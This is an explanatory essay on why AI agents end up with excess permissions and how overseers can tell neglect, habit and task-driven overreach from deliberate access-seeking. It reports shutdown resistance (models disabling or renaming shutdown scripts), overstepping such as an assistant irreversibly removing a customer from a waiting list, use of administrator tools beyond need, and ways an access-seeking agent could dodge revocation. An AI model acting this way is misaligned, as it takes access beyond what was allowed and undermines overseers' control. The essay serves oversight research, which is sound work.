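# Telling incidental growth of AI agents' permissions from deliberate access-seeking

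## How an agent's permissions grow, and four possible explanations

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools, files and accounts. While a chatbot can explain how to write a sales report, an agent can open the company's database, pull out the week's figures, write the report and email it. It needs permissions to do this, and agents that work for weeks or months tend to end up with more permissions than their tasks require. Sometimes people have granted access and forgotten to withdraw it. Sometimes the agent has misjudged what it needs, or training has left it with a leaning towards powerful tools. An agent might also seek access for what the access would let it do later. Telling these cases apart is the job of the overseer, the person, team or automated reviewer that grants an agent's permissions and judges its conduct.

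### Permissions and least privilege

Much of the vocabulary comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their glossary defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, so reading a file and writing to it (changing it) are separate permissions. Granting a permission means authorising someone to use it, and revoking it means taking it away. Whoever receives the authorisation is the principal, which is also the unit of accountability. An agent may be a principal with its own account, or it may use the account of the person it works for. A request is a message in which the agent asks for a permission it lacks. Often the agent sends no request, because it already has a dozen tools and picks one. A permission may last for one use or one task, or have no end date.

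The relevant security rule is least privilege. The *least privilege* entry from NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines it as the principle that a system should restrict its users, and the programs acting for them, to the minimum access they need for their assigned tasks. Any access an agent requests, holds or uses beyond what it needs for its present task is excess access.

The rule is useful even when an agent has no worrying motives. Six cyber security agencies from five countries give an imagined example in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker later breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, and changes contracts and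 approves payments under a name that appears trustworthy in the logs.

### Twelve weeks of a sales-report agent

Suppose a furniture wholesaler sets up an agent to write a sales report every Monday. The steps in this example are ordinary.

| Week | What happened | What the agent asked for and got | What would have been enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sales team sets up the report | Read access to the orders table | The same |
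| 3 | The sales manager wants returns deducted from the totals | Read access to the whole database | Read access to the returns table |
| 6 | Duplicate orders inflate the totals, and the usual correction tool times out | Write access to the whole database "until the duplicates are gone" | A second try with the correction tool |
| 8 | The agent's key expires over a weekend and Monday's report fails | A key with no expiry date | A new key with a later date |
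| 11 | The manager asks why the northern region had a poor week | Read access to all staff calendars | A list of that region's absences |

The duplicates disappeared in week 7, but nobody revoked the write access. By week 12, an agent whose job is to read two tables and write a page of text can see when everyone is away and can alter any record in the company. The key that lets it alter records, a long secret string it presents instead of a password, never expires.

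Each step has a respectable reason. Microsoft's security advice on agents describes almost the same path. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick, the work expands to fixing problems, and the team adds wider write access than it meant to. Microsoft adds that temporary access with no expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. The key is even easier to defend. On Google's cloud platform, a downloaded key stays valid until somebody deletes it. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing service account keys* recommends avoiding expiry dates for production work, because an expired key can cause an outage, and replacing keys on a schedule instead. Calendar permissions commonly cover either one signed-in user's calendar or everybody's, and a program that runs at six in the morning with nobody signed in will tend to get access to everybody's.

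The permissions also carry more risk together than an overseer sees when approving them one at a time. For example, an agent that can edit the database and view the staff calendars can change a record in the week when the only person who would notice is on holiday.

### Four explanations of one record

Incidental accretion is growth in an agent's permissions that comes from human grants, failure to revoke them, or the agent's own mistakes and uncertainty, with no aim of gaining access. Under this explanation, the wholesaler's database engineer used a ready-made "read everything" role in week 3, and in week 7 nobody was responsible for removing write access. The agent may have contributed by not knowing that returns had their own table. Security staff knew this pattern from ordinary software accounts long before agents arrived. Okta's *Privilege creep in NHIs and the principle of least privilege*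 (NHIs are "non-human identities", the accounts that programs use) describes it as rarely intentional and attributes it to, among other things, companies automating the granting of access but leaving the removal to people.

A learned habit is a trained tendency to reach for broader access, without any plan for using it later. An agent with this habit might ask for the whole database in week 3 simply because it tends to make broad requests. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a test that can detect this habit. Each of its 544 simulated tasks offers three modest tools and three powerful ones, any of which can do the job alone. Some models chose a powerful tool on the first call, before anything had gone wrong. In a rerun of the test reported in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson,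 Vallati and colleagues, 2026), the small open model Llama-3.1-8B did so in 12.9% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.2%. The simulated tasks end after five turns, which leaves little chance to use extra access later, so a habit is a more natural explanation for these choices than a plan. Misjudging which tools were powerful would also produce them.

Task-bound overreach means taking unneeded or unauthorised access because it helps to finish the current task. Week 6 may be an example, because the correction tool timed out, the report was due, and write access to everything would get it done. In the benchmark, Parkinson and colleagues found that the model Qwen3-30B used a powerful tool in 6.1% of tasks when every tool worked. When each modest tool failed on its first call, the model moved to a powerful one before trying all the modest ones in 63.4% of tasks. Yang and colleagues attribute such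 escalation to growing doubt about whether the modest tools could do the job, which would make part of it honest error rather than overreach.

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on an AI assistant whose task was to book gym classes for its user. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. Nothing in the account suggests that the assistant sought control of the booking system for any other purpose.

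Strategic accumulation means seeking access for its usefulness beyond the current task. Under this explanation, the agent wanted the key in week 8 because it would outlast the next review, and the calendars in week 11 because they show who is watching and when. The purpose can also be harmless. An agent that collects permissions because next quarter's reports might need them is accumulating strategically too, and its overseer has still lost track of what it can do and why.

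Overreach and accumulation both involve an instrumental motive, meaning that the agent wants access in order to achieve something else. Here, an agent "wants" access if its choices depend on what the access makes possible, whether or not it has feelings.

### What a choice between drift and scheming leaves out

Learned habit and task-bound overreach are neither drift, where access grows without anyone intending it, nor scheming, where an agent hides aims of its own while appearing to cooperate. People who discuss such cases often consider only drift and scheming, and an overseer who does so will misclassify the other two. If the overseer finds that the agent chose the broader permission, they may conclude too quickly that it is scheming. If they find no hidden plan, they may dismiss the growth as drift and leave in place an agent that will do the same thing again.

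The two categories don't easily fit the results of one shutdown experiment. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, a 2025 write-up, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems, then told it that fetching the next one would shut its machine down. In some runs the model tried to disable the shutdown script or rename the file. Its written reasoning showed that it was looking for a way to finish the maths, or at least save its answers, and it often wondered whether the shutdown was part of the puzzle. The team contrasted accident, where neither user nor model intends harm, with misalignment, where a model pursues its own agenda, and judged that the evidence pointed to accident. Task-bound overreach fits better than either, because the model acted deliberately but was trying to complete the work its user had set.

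One agent's record can contain all four, in which case any single explanation would be wrong for most of its entries. At the wholesaler, habit might explain the request in week 3, and overreach the one in week 6. The agent then kept its write access through weeks 7 to 12 because of human neglect. Even if it had planned none of this, it could notice in week 11 what its permissions made possible and begin requesting access with that in mind.

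Strategic accumulation is worth taking seriously even before anyone has caught an agent doing it, because of a thesis called instrumental convergence. It holds that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation, because those means help with nearly any goal. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer notes the common concern that many different objectives give an AI system an incentive to preserve itself. The same argument, which also has formal versions, applies to access. A sales-report agent and a gym-booking agent have unrelated purposes, but a key that never expires would be useful to both.

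How far the thesis supports a separate category for strategic accumulation is disputed. In the comments on the shutdown experiment, one of its authors distinguished "narrow" instrumental convergence, where a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, from a "general" tendency that a model carries from one setting to another. The author thought the narrow kind was enough to explain the results. A critic replied that the difference hardly affects the danger, because a model that concludes in each new session that staying switched on is useful will behave much like one with a standing drive. The author answered that if the tendency comes from the session's goal, people can write limits into that goal and tell the model that the limits come first. For permissions, the author's distinction seems worth keeping, mainly because an overseer can use it to decide what to try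 next. But the critic's point still applies to long-running agents, because when a task lasts a year, overreach for the task's sake can look very much like accumulation.

### Why the motive changes the response

If the wholesaler's agent gained its access through neglect, the overseer can solve the problem by revoking access to everything except the two tables the report needs and setting end dates on what remains.

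If the cause is a learned habit, the same clean-up lasts only until the next request, because the model will carry the tendency to the next database. Instructions and training help if they address privilege directly. Yang and colleagues found that training one Qwen model to refuse harmful requests did not improve its choice of tools, and its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training that targeted least privilege lowered the rate for another model, Qwen3-8B, to 27%, compared with 64.9% in the main test. Parkinson and colleagues did no retraining, but told models to prefer the least privilege and labelled each tool with its power. For the large model Qwen3.5-397B, the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

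An agent that overreaches for its task often has two conflicting instructions, and the overseer can specify which takes priority. In the shutdown experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight to the step that would shut it down in only 7% of runs under the original instructions. This rose to 84% when the instructions told it in advance that it must allow a shutdown, and to 100% across 1,000 runs when they made clear that this took precedence over everything else. It remained at 100% when the team told the model that it would be wiped and replaced. The same clarification ended the resistance in two OpenAI models. But explicit instructions are not always so effective. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, tested thirteen models and found that some interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs despite an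 explicit instruction not to.

If an agent wants access for later use, a rule blocks only one way of getting it. When the overseer revokes its database key, the agent may ask a different team for a new one, work through another agent's account, or use a copy it has already saved. It may also comply and wait. The overseer then has to look for copies and other accounts, and rely on controls that work whatever the agent decides. Treating every forgotten permission this way would make agents too expensive to use. But it would also be a mistake to send a polite clarification to an agent that is deliberately seeking access, because the agent would learn from it what its overseer checks.

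An agent's response to a clear rule may not reliably show whether it was confused or strategic, because a confused agent might also break the rule. Schlatter's result suggests that having an unfinished task may be enough to make an agent override a rule. Parkinson and colleagues showed the model DeepSeek-v3.2 how powerful each tool was, without telling it to prefer the modest ones. Its premature use of powerful tools fell by 12.9 percentage points, but its use of them after trying every modest tool once rose by 21.3 points. An overseer would see the agent take in the information and still use a powerful tool a few steps later, even though this required no strategy, only a task that still looked unfinished. If an agent makes no further attempts after a clear rule, that is also hard to interpret, because an agent that is waiting looks the same as one that has understood.

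The agent's requests are also hard to interpret. In week 8 the wholesaler's agent truthfully writes that its key expired, that the Monday report failed, and that a key without an expiry date would prevent this. An agent repeating a common engineering practice would write the same message, as would one that cared only about next Monday's report or one that wanted to outlast the next review. The last of these would also have good reason to delay the request until a report had just failed. The message helps the overseer choose between explanations only if it is more likely under one than another. If nine in ten agents would ask for such a key after a failed Monday report, whether or not they had further plans, the request leaves the overseer exactly as unsure as before.

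## Measuring when an agent has more access than its task needs

An overseer has to decide how much access a task needs before asking why an agent has more. The standard is a minimal sufficient set, which is a set of permissions that allows the task but would no longer allow it if any permission were removed or replaced with a narrower one. Any access beyond such a set is excess. For the furniture wholesaler's weekly report, read access to the orders and returns tables is a minimal sufficient set.

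### Requested, held and used

Suppose the wholesaler's database has 40 tables and the report needs only two. An overseer could then find excess access in one place and miss it in another.

| What happened | Tables requested | Tables held | Tables used | Where the excess appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for two tables and the engineer gives it the "read everything" role | 2 | 40 | 2 | Held |
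| The agent asks for everything and the engineer grants two tables | 40 | 2 | 2 | Requested |
| The agent asks for everything, gets it and reads two tables | 40 | 40 | 2 | Requested and held |
| The agent asks for two tables, gets everything and looks through nine | 2 | 40 | 9 | Held and used |

An agent's permissions reflect the choices of the people who set it up and use it more than the agent's own behaviour. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that a coding agent inherits access to files, credentials and the network as soon as someone installs it. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) describe an agent asked to summarise the open issues in one GitHub project. The task needs two read-only tools. If the user signs in with an older type of access token, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes,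 and can use them in every project the user can reach. This access determines the most an attacker could do through the agent, so it matters for safety even though the agent never asked for it.

A refused request doesn't change which permissions the agent holds or uses, so an overseer has to log requests separately. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, do this with a broker, a program that inspects each action before it runs and its effects afterwards. The broker scores actions from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting many things at once, and leaving lasting changes. For each kind, Tu and Tu take the highest score in the run and subtract the level they had set as sufficient for the task. Any positive remainder is excess, even if the broker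 blocked the action. The small model Qwen3.5-4B finished its task but showed excess in 4.56% of runs, which fell to 0.79% after training that penalised excess. Because the measure keeps only the highest score, fifty unneeded changes can count the same as one.

Logs of use have a different weakness, because a tool may do more than the agent's call suggests. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) therefore separates the effects an agent requests from the effects its action produces. If a company replaces a local test program with one that reports to a remote service, the same call by the agent can now send data outside the company.

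Counting permissions also leaves out how long the agent keeps them. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose measuring "authority-time", which is the agent's extra authority added up over the minutes it holds it. In their simulated example, an agent fixing broken code reads it first, asks for write access when it knows what to change, and gives that access up six minutes later. If it had asked for everything at the start, it would have held write access for 20 minutes, but the permission count would have been the same.

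### Why there may be no single smallest set

People usually state the rule of least privilege as though each task had one smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) checks this assumption against Microsoft's and Google's published tables of what each permission allows. It compares grants, each made up of one or more permissions, by the operations they allow. One grant is smaller than another only if the larger one allows all the same operations and at least one more. If each grant allows an operation that the other doesn't, neither is smaller.

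Xu generated tasks by grouping related operations in the published tables, then found every minimal sufficient grant for each task. On Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software reaches Microsoft's email, calendars and files, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had more than one such grant, depending on the type of sign-in. On Google, only 3.2% did, probably because Google divides its permissions more finely. A task's minimal grants always allow different operations, since two that allowed the same operations would count as one.

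Permissions that are each sufficient for the same task can differ widely in what else they allow. Reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, requires either a BigQuery permission or a general read-only permission. The BigQuery permission allows 286 operations across 10 services, and 144 of them change something. The read-only permission allows 565 operations across 27 services, and Xu counts 61 of them as making changes. An overseer worried about leaks would probably prefer the BigQuery permission, and one worried about damage would probably prefer the read-only one. For editing a message in Microsoft Teams, one minimal grant allows 6 operations and another allows 265.

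Microsoft gives almost every Graph permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but this risk scale often doesn't distinguish between competing permissions. In the two main types of sign-in, 67.4% and 74.4% of the competing pairs have the same level. A permission that reaches 11 endpoints (the addresses at which software requests an operation) has the same level as one that reaches 355. Xu also compared the pairs by number of operations, number of changes allowed, number of services reached, and whether each grant included administrative powers. For 28.7% of the Google pairs, two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite orders.

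Xu built the tasks from the permission tables, so these percentages describe the tables rather than the work that agents do. The 33.3% figure also comes from only 24 tasks. But the BigQuery and Teams examples involve ordinary requests, and an overseer deciding whether to approve one faces the same choice however often such requests come up.

Xu then had six leading AI models choose from lists of grants that would all do the job, some minimal and some larger, and told them to add as little authority as possible. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but chose the one allowing the fewest operations in only 74.1%. An overseer counting operations would therefore find excess in about a quarter of the decisions, almost all of which would pass a check for minimality. Some of that apparent excess may arise because the models didn't know how much each permission allowed. In a separate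 experiment where every option was minimal, they picked the narrowest 54.6% of the time when they saw only the permissions' names, and 79.9% when Xu also told them how many operations each one allowed.

Benchmark designers usually avoid this problem by leaving out the unclear cases, as Yang and colleagues did for ToolPrivBench. An overseer of a working agent can't do that. Zhang and Zhang note that two workable plans for one task may need different resources, such as a local password or a remote service. The same agent's needs can also change during a task. A coding agent that has finished testing and is ready to publish its changes needs write access to a remote server, which would have been excessive an hour earlier. Zhang and Zhang warn against simply following the agent's own account of what it needs, since the agent would then be helping to justify being given more access.

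In many systems, even the smallest available permission allows more than the task needs. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, give the example of a user who wants an agent to send $100 to Bob. OAuth, the usual method for letting one program act for a user in another, can let the agent make transfers, but an ordinary OAuth permission doesn't specify Bob or the $100. The agent then has more access than its task needs, but only the least it could have been given. The task's needs are the better baseline for estimating possible damage, but it seems fairer to judge the agent's conduct against the smallest permission available, because the agent couldn't have asked for less.

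An overseer can estimate the minimal set of permissions for a task by experiment. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the permissions requested in the instruction files that coding agents read, by removing one at a time and rerunning the task. If the result still passes its tests, the paper classes that permission as unnecessary for the task. The method is practical but has two limits. If either of two permissions is enough, each will look unnecessary while the other is present, and an overseer who removes both will break the task. A permission that the agent needs only when something goes wrong will also look unnecessary in a run without problems.

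### How well models judge what they need

If people find it hard to say what a task requires, agents may too. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic terminal tasks. A model sees each task and the files on the machine, then writes a policy specifying which files an agent may read, change or run. People have reviewed the correct answers, and automatic checks test whether the task still works under the model's policy and whether an attack would succeed. (An unrelated benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, also called AuthBench, tests whether servers block calls that the user's task does not imply.)

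Leading models often both left out permissions that the task needed and granted others that it never used, including access to sensitive files. Giving a model more time to reason didn't fix this. Instead, each model made its own kind of mistake more consistently, writing policies that were either too broad and exposed sensitive files or too tight for the task to work.

This pattern is hard to explain by a desire for access alone, because an agent that wanted access would have no obvious reason to leave out files it needed. Poor judgement explains both errors. It also fits the remedy that Yan and colleagues tried, in which the model first simulates the task step by step and lists everything it might need, then questions each entry. This raised success on tasks involving sensitive files by up to 15.8% for the models that had been too strict, and made attacks less successful for every model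 tested. However, the models wrote these policies before any work began, and an agent halfway through a failing job may behave differently.

### How much slack an honest agent asks for

An agent with good judgement and no interest in access for its own sake would still ask for more than it ends up using if it had to ask before knowing exactly what it needed. Suppose the wholesaler's agent must request its tables before starting a new report, and is equally likely to need any number from 1 to 10. Let *u* be the harm from each table it needs but lacks, through delays and further requests, and *o* the harm from each table it holds but doesn't use, through extra risk.

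Take the decision whether to add a *k*th table to the request. If the agent needs at least *k* tables, the addition saves *u*. If it needs fewer, the addition wastes *o*. So the agent should add the table as long as

*u* × P(need ≥ *k*) > *o* × P(need < *k*),

where P means "the probability that". Since the two probabilities add up to 1, this is the same as

P(need < *k*) < *u*/(*u* + *o*).

The agent should therefore keep adding tables to its request until the chance that it has enough reaches *u*/(*u* + *o*). This amount is the *u*/(*u* + *o*) quantile of its possible need. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's stock without knowing how many customers will come. *AIM-Bench* (2025), which tests AI agents as inventory managers, calls the same two costs "underage" and "overage".

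With *u* = 9 and *o* = 1, the quantile is 9/10, so the agent asks for nine tables. It needs nine or more in a fifth of cases and otherwise leaves between one and eight unused. On average, it leaves (8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1)/10 = 3.6 tables unused. If *u* and *o* are equal, the agent asks for five tables and leaves an average of (4 + 3 + 2 + 1)/10 = 1 unused. The table below keeps *u* at 9 and varies *o*.

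| Cost of an unused table (*o*) | Tables requested | Average number unused | Average number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 27 | 3 | 0.3 | 2.8 |

At *o* = 1, requests for nine and ten tables have the same expected total cost, as do requests for five and six at *o* = 9. The smaller request is listed in both cases. An overseer who insisted on five tables when *o* = 1 would reduce the idle access from 3.6 tables to 1, but would raise the expected total cost from 4.5 to 14.5.

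How much harm a real shortage of access does depends partly on the agent. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports that when 12 coding agents were tested under several levels of security policy, the effects on performance and cost varied from model to model. But an agent usually sees no downside to access it isn't using. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa observe that the tools agents use rarely show them the downsides of the access they already hold. An agent in that position is effectively on the first row of the table, and will ask for everything it might conceivably need.

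The exact numbers depend on how the penalty for a shortage varies with its size. Suppose a report that lacks one table is as useless as a report that lacks five, so any shortage carries the same penalty of 9. The agent still asks for nine tables when the penalty for each unused table is 1, but for only one or two when that penalty is 9. An overseer would have to know quite a lot about the job to say what the right request was.

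Excess access alone is therefore not evidence of motive. An agent that leaves an average of 3.6 tables unused may be doing what its overseer would want, given the tradeoffs.

### Testing the response to cost

An overseer can, however, vary *o*, the penalty for idle access, and see how the agent responds. An honest agent that understands the penalties should cut its request from nine tables to five as *o* rises from 1 to 9. An agent with a fixed habit of asking for everything would not change its request.

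In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, proposed that intelligence staff spend tokens to see documents, with riskier access costing more. Later schemes relied on the threat of an audit to stop employees from overspending. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa adapt this kind of pricing for AI agents. Their agent starts with little access and leases more for a limited time, paying from a budget that slowly refills. In their example, permission to read has a weight of 1, permission to write 3, and administrative control 9. The price also rises if the agent keeps asking or comes close to a forbidden combination, such as holding private data while able to publish. The agent can see the cost of access it isn't using and return it early. A separate system enforces the budget, because the threat of an audit wouldn't deter an agent.

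A proposed experiment, not yet run, would compare four conditions: no information about cost, an instruction to prefer the least privilege, visible prices without a budget, and visible prices with an enforced budget. The proposal describes two ways the experiment could fail. Agents might ignore the prices, or they might save so much that they don't finish the task.

Ignoring the prices wouldn't show that an agent wanted the access. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested three older models on the newspaper seller's problem over many rounds. All three ordered too little when a high profit margin made a large order best, and too much when a low margin made a small order best. GPT-4 strayed from the best order by up to 70% more than people do, though it had no use for the unsold stock. It was just bad at responding to costs. The models' biases persisted even when the researchers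 supplied the correct formula. But GPT-4o came close to the best orders. Since models differ in this way, an overseer would need to know how a particular model responds to prices in general before drawing conclusions from how it responds to the price of access.

An agent that sharply reduces its requests when the penalty for unused access rises isn't necessarily innocent either. Suppose an agent that strategically accumulates access gains 8 from every unused table, because the table may be useful later. If the overseer sets a penalty of 9 per unused table, the agent's net loss on each is 1, and it asks for nine tables. An honest but very cautious agent, which believes that each missing table would lose it 81 rather than 9, also asks for nine. If the overseer raises the penalty to 17, the accumulating agent drops to five tables while the cautious one stays at nine. An overseer who expected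 the accumulating agent to respond less to the penalty would therefore accuse the cautious one.

A low charge separates the two agents better. At a charge of 5, the accumulating agent makes a net gain of 3 on every table it doesn't use, so it has a reason to ask for all 40. The cautious agent stops at ten, because it knows the report can't need more and it would be charged for each extra table. Requesting access that can't help with the present task, despite the charge, is harder to explain as caution than requesting everything the task might need. Habit or confusion could still lead to such a request, and the AuthBench results suggest that models often misjudge what a task requires. The overseer would therefore have to tell the agent that the report could need at most ten tables, and check that it had understood, before treating a request for an eleventh as evidence of deliberate access-seeking.

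## How access grows without a strategy

An overseer needs to know roughly how much of an agent's excess access comes from ordinary neglect, error and habit before inferring a strategy from it.

### Broad grants and borrowed accounts

An agent's first permissions tend to be broad because the person granting them doesn't yet know what the agent will do. *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used*, from the cloud security company Sonrai Security, describes teams granting permissions widely when they launch a system, or copying a role from an older system because that is faster than writing a narrow one. The new system then inherits the older one's excess permissions.

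Designers have a further reason to give AI agents broad access. Wu, Yang and colleagues point out in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that an agent can use a tool or file only if it knows it exists, so designers often expose everything in case a request calls for it. Agents that use a person's account or computer also get that person's access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour, in which an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to a shared computing cluster.

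Most of the access that organisations grant this way goes unused. Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) found that accounts on the main cloud platforms used 1% of the permissions they held. Accounts belonging to programs, scripts and virtual machines used less than 5%. AI services now run in the same environments. According to Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026*, 18% of organisations have roles with seriously excessive permissions that Amazon's AI services can take on immediately. Both companies sell security products, and their figures depend on their methods, so the exact percentages call for some caution.

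A script that copies files overnight has no motives, yet the accounts of such programs held at least twenty permissions for every one they used. An AI agent that uses 5% of its permissions therefore looks like ordinary software in this respect.

### Exceptions and routine approval

An agent's requests for approval interrupt people, so people look for ways to stop them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. A user can avoid some of these prompts by writing an allow-rule, which approves a type of command in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule by hand. For 5%, the rule allowed any command. Another 43% allowed a programming language such as Python, which is almost as broad, since an agent can run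 nearly any command from a Python script. The share of users with hand-written rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

A user who writes a rule letting an agent run Python probably wants it to run some tests without asking each time. But the rule stays in the settings file after the tests have finished. Some users switch off permission checks altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions started that way.

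Users who still see prompts approve 97% of them, compared with 93% in Anthropic's earlier account. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with an agent, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

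The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The fall during sessions is harder to attribute to the artificial setting, although testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

People also approve unneeded access when they have time to think. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding what data it could share. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task didn't need, and the researchers warned participants that this might happen. When participants mistook an unneeded item for a necessary one, they shared it 78.2% of the time, and 30.2% of the time they chose "always share", which gave the assistant standing permission.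 Even when they recognised an item as unnecessary, they shared it in about 38% of cases.

An approval in the log therefore shows that someone clicked "approve", but little about whether anyone judged the access necessary. It also shows little about the agent, which didn't have to be persuasive to get the access it asked for.

### Access that nobody takes back

Granting access usually unblocks somebody's work, while revoking it helps nobody in particular and may break something. According to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*, the share of user accounts on Amazon's cloud with access keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. Microsoft (2023) found that about 80% of the accounts belonging to programs were inactive, twice the share in 2021, but still had their permissions.

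Without revocation, an agent's access can keep growing even if its behavior doesn't change. Suppose an agent does one task a week, asks for one unneeded permission in every ten tasks, and has an approver who grants 97% of requests. If nobody revokes anything, after a year it will hold about five unneeded permissions on average (52 × 0.1 × 0.97 = 5.04). If somebody removes the unneeded ones every four weeks, it will hold about 0.4 on average just before each clean-up. Halving the rate of unneeded requests, without any clean-ups, would still leave it with about 2.5 at the end of the year.

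### Confused developers and Android apps

Before AI agents, developers of phone apps often asked for too many permissions. In early versions of Android, users had to accept an app's whole list of permissions or cancel the installation. There were about 130 permissions, and Vidas, Christin and Cranor note in *Curbing Android Permission Creep* that the developer alone chose which to request.

Felt, Chin and colleagues built a program called Stowaway to check those choices (*Android Permissions Demystified*, 2011). It finds the system functions that an app calls, works out which permissions those calls need, and compares them with the ones the app requests. Of 940 apps, about a third requested more permissions than they needed. More than half of these had only one extra permission, and 6% had more than four.

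The researchers concluded that most of these developers were trying to follow least privilege but making mistakes. Android's documentation listed permission requirements for 78 functions, while testing found 1,259 functions that required permissions. The documentation also contained six errors. Developers filled the gaps with guesses and advice from message boards, and added permissions hoping to make their apps work.

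The small size of the excess supports this explanation, since a developer who set out to collect people's data would have had little reason to stop at one unneeded permission. But Stowaway could detect only permissions that an app never used. It would not have flagged an app that requested access to the user's contacts and then copied them all to a server. An overseer who compares an AI agent's permissions with its use of them will likewise miss any unneeded permission that the agent uses, and will mostly find excess caused by confusion and neglect.

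### Powerful tools when modest ones would do

AI agents can make the same mistake. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude had to set up read-only access to billing data but chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. An automatic check stopped it. Claude might not have known about a narrower role, or it might have chosen one that was certain to work.

Anthropic sorts its agents' dangerous actions by four causes. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect. In "overeager" behaviour, which is close to task-bound overreach, it understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. The other two causes are instructions planted by an attacker and misalignment, where the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic said it was not then seeing misalignment in practice. The scheme has no category for learned habits, so an agent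 that picks administrator roles by reflex would probably count as mistaken or overeager.

Yang and colleagues designed ToolPrivBench, published in June 2026, to rule out one innocent reason for choosing a powerful tool, which is that the modest tools can't do the job. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that each of the six tools in each of the 544 scenarios could do the job alone. The first call to any modest tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call to the same tool succeeds. The powerful tools work the first time. The benchmark records a violation if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying every modest one.

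Six of the eleven models tested committed violations in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rates were 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, both small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

GPT-5.2, a fairly restrained model, chose powerful tools more often after failures. It chose one straight away in 5 scenarios, after trying one modest tool in 13, and after trying two in 35, so about nine in ten of its violations followed a failure. The raw counts understate the increase, because runs in which the model had already retried a tool successfully no longer needed another. Even if every remaining run had reached the next stage, the rate would have risen from 0.9% (5 of 544) to 2.4% (13 of 539) and then 6.7% (35 of 526).

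Two runs by another small model, Qwen3-4B, illustrate the difference. In one, a user wanted a higher request limit for a service on a test system. The model called an administrator's override first, although nothing had failed and three ordinary tools were available. In the other, a user wanted to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool returned an error with a request to try again, and the model switched to an administrator's tool that ignores the college's enrolment rules. Eagerness to finish could explain the second run, but it is unlikely to explain the first. There, the model more likely acted out of habit or misread the tools.

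The kinds of power that models chose also hint at motive. Most models used tools with higher authority, or tools that skip safety checks, much more often than tools that affect more people or systems than the task requires. For Qwen3.5-397B, the rates were 42.4%, 45.7% and 13.1%. Yang and colleagues suggest that models prefer tools that loosen the constraints on completing the task. An agent trying to widen its reach would more likely prefer tools that affect more people or systems. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't fit the overall pattern. They most often chose tools that make lasting changes where temporary ones would do, at 16.5% and 6.6%. There were only 91 scenarios of this type, so Claude's figure represents six runs.

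### How much of this is ignorance

A model may choose a powerful tool because it doesn't realise the tool is powerful, in which case it can't be blamed for the choice. In October 2026 Parkinson and colleagues tested this explanation by rerunning ToolPrivBench on eight models with labels on the tools. Each label gave a privilege class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. The other conditions were no extra information, an instruction to prefer the least privilege, the labels and the instruction together, and irrelevant labels giving each tool's typical response time. The experiment included 27,456 runs, counting some smaller side tests.

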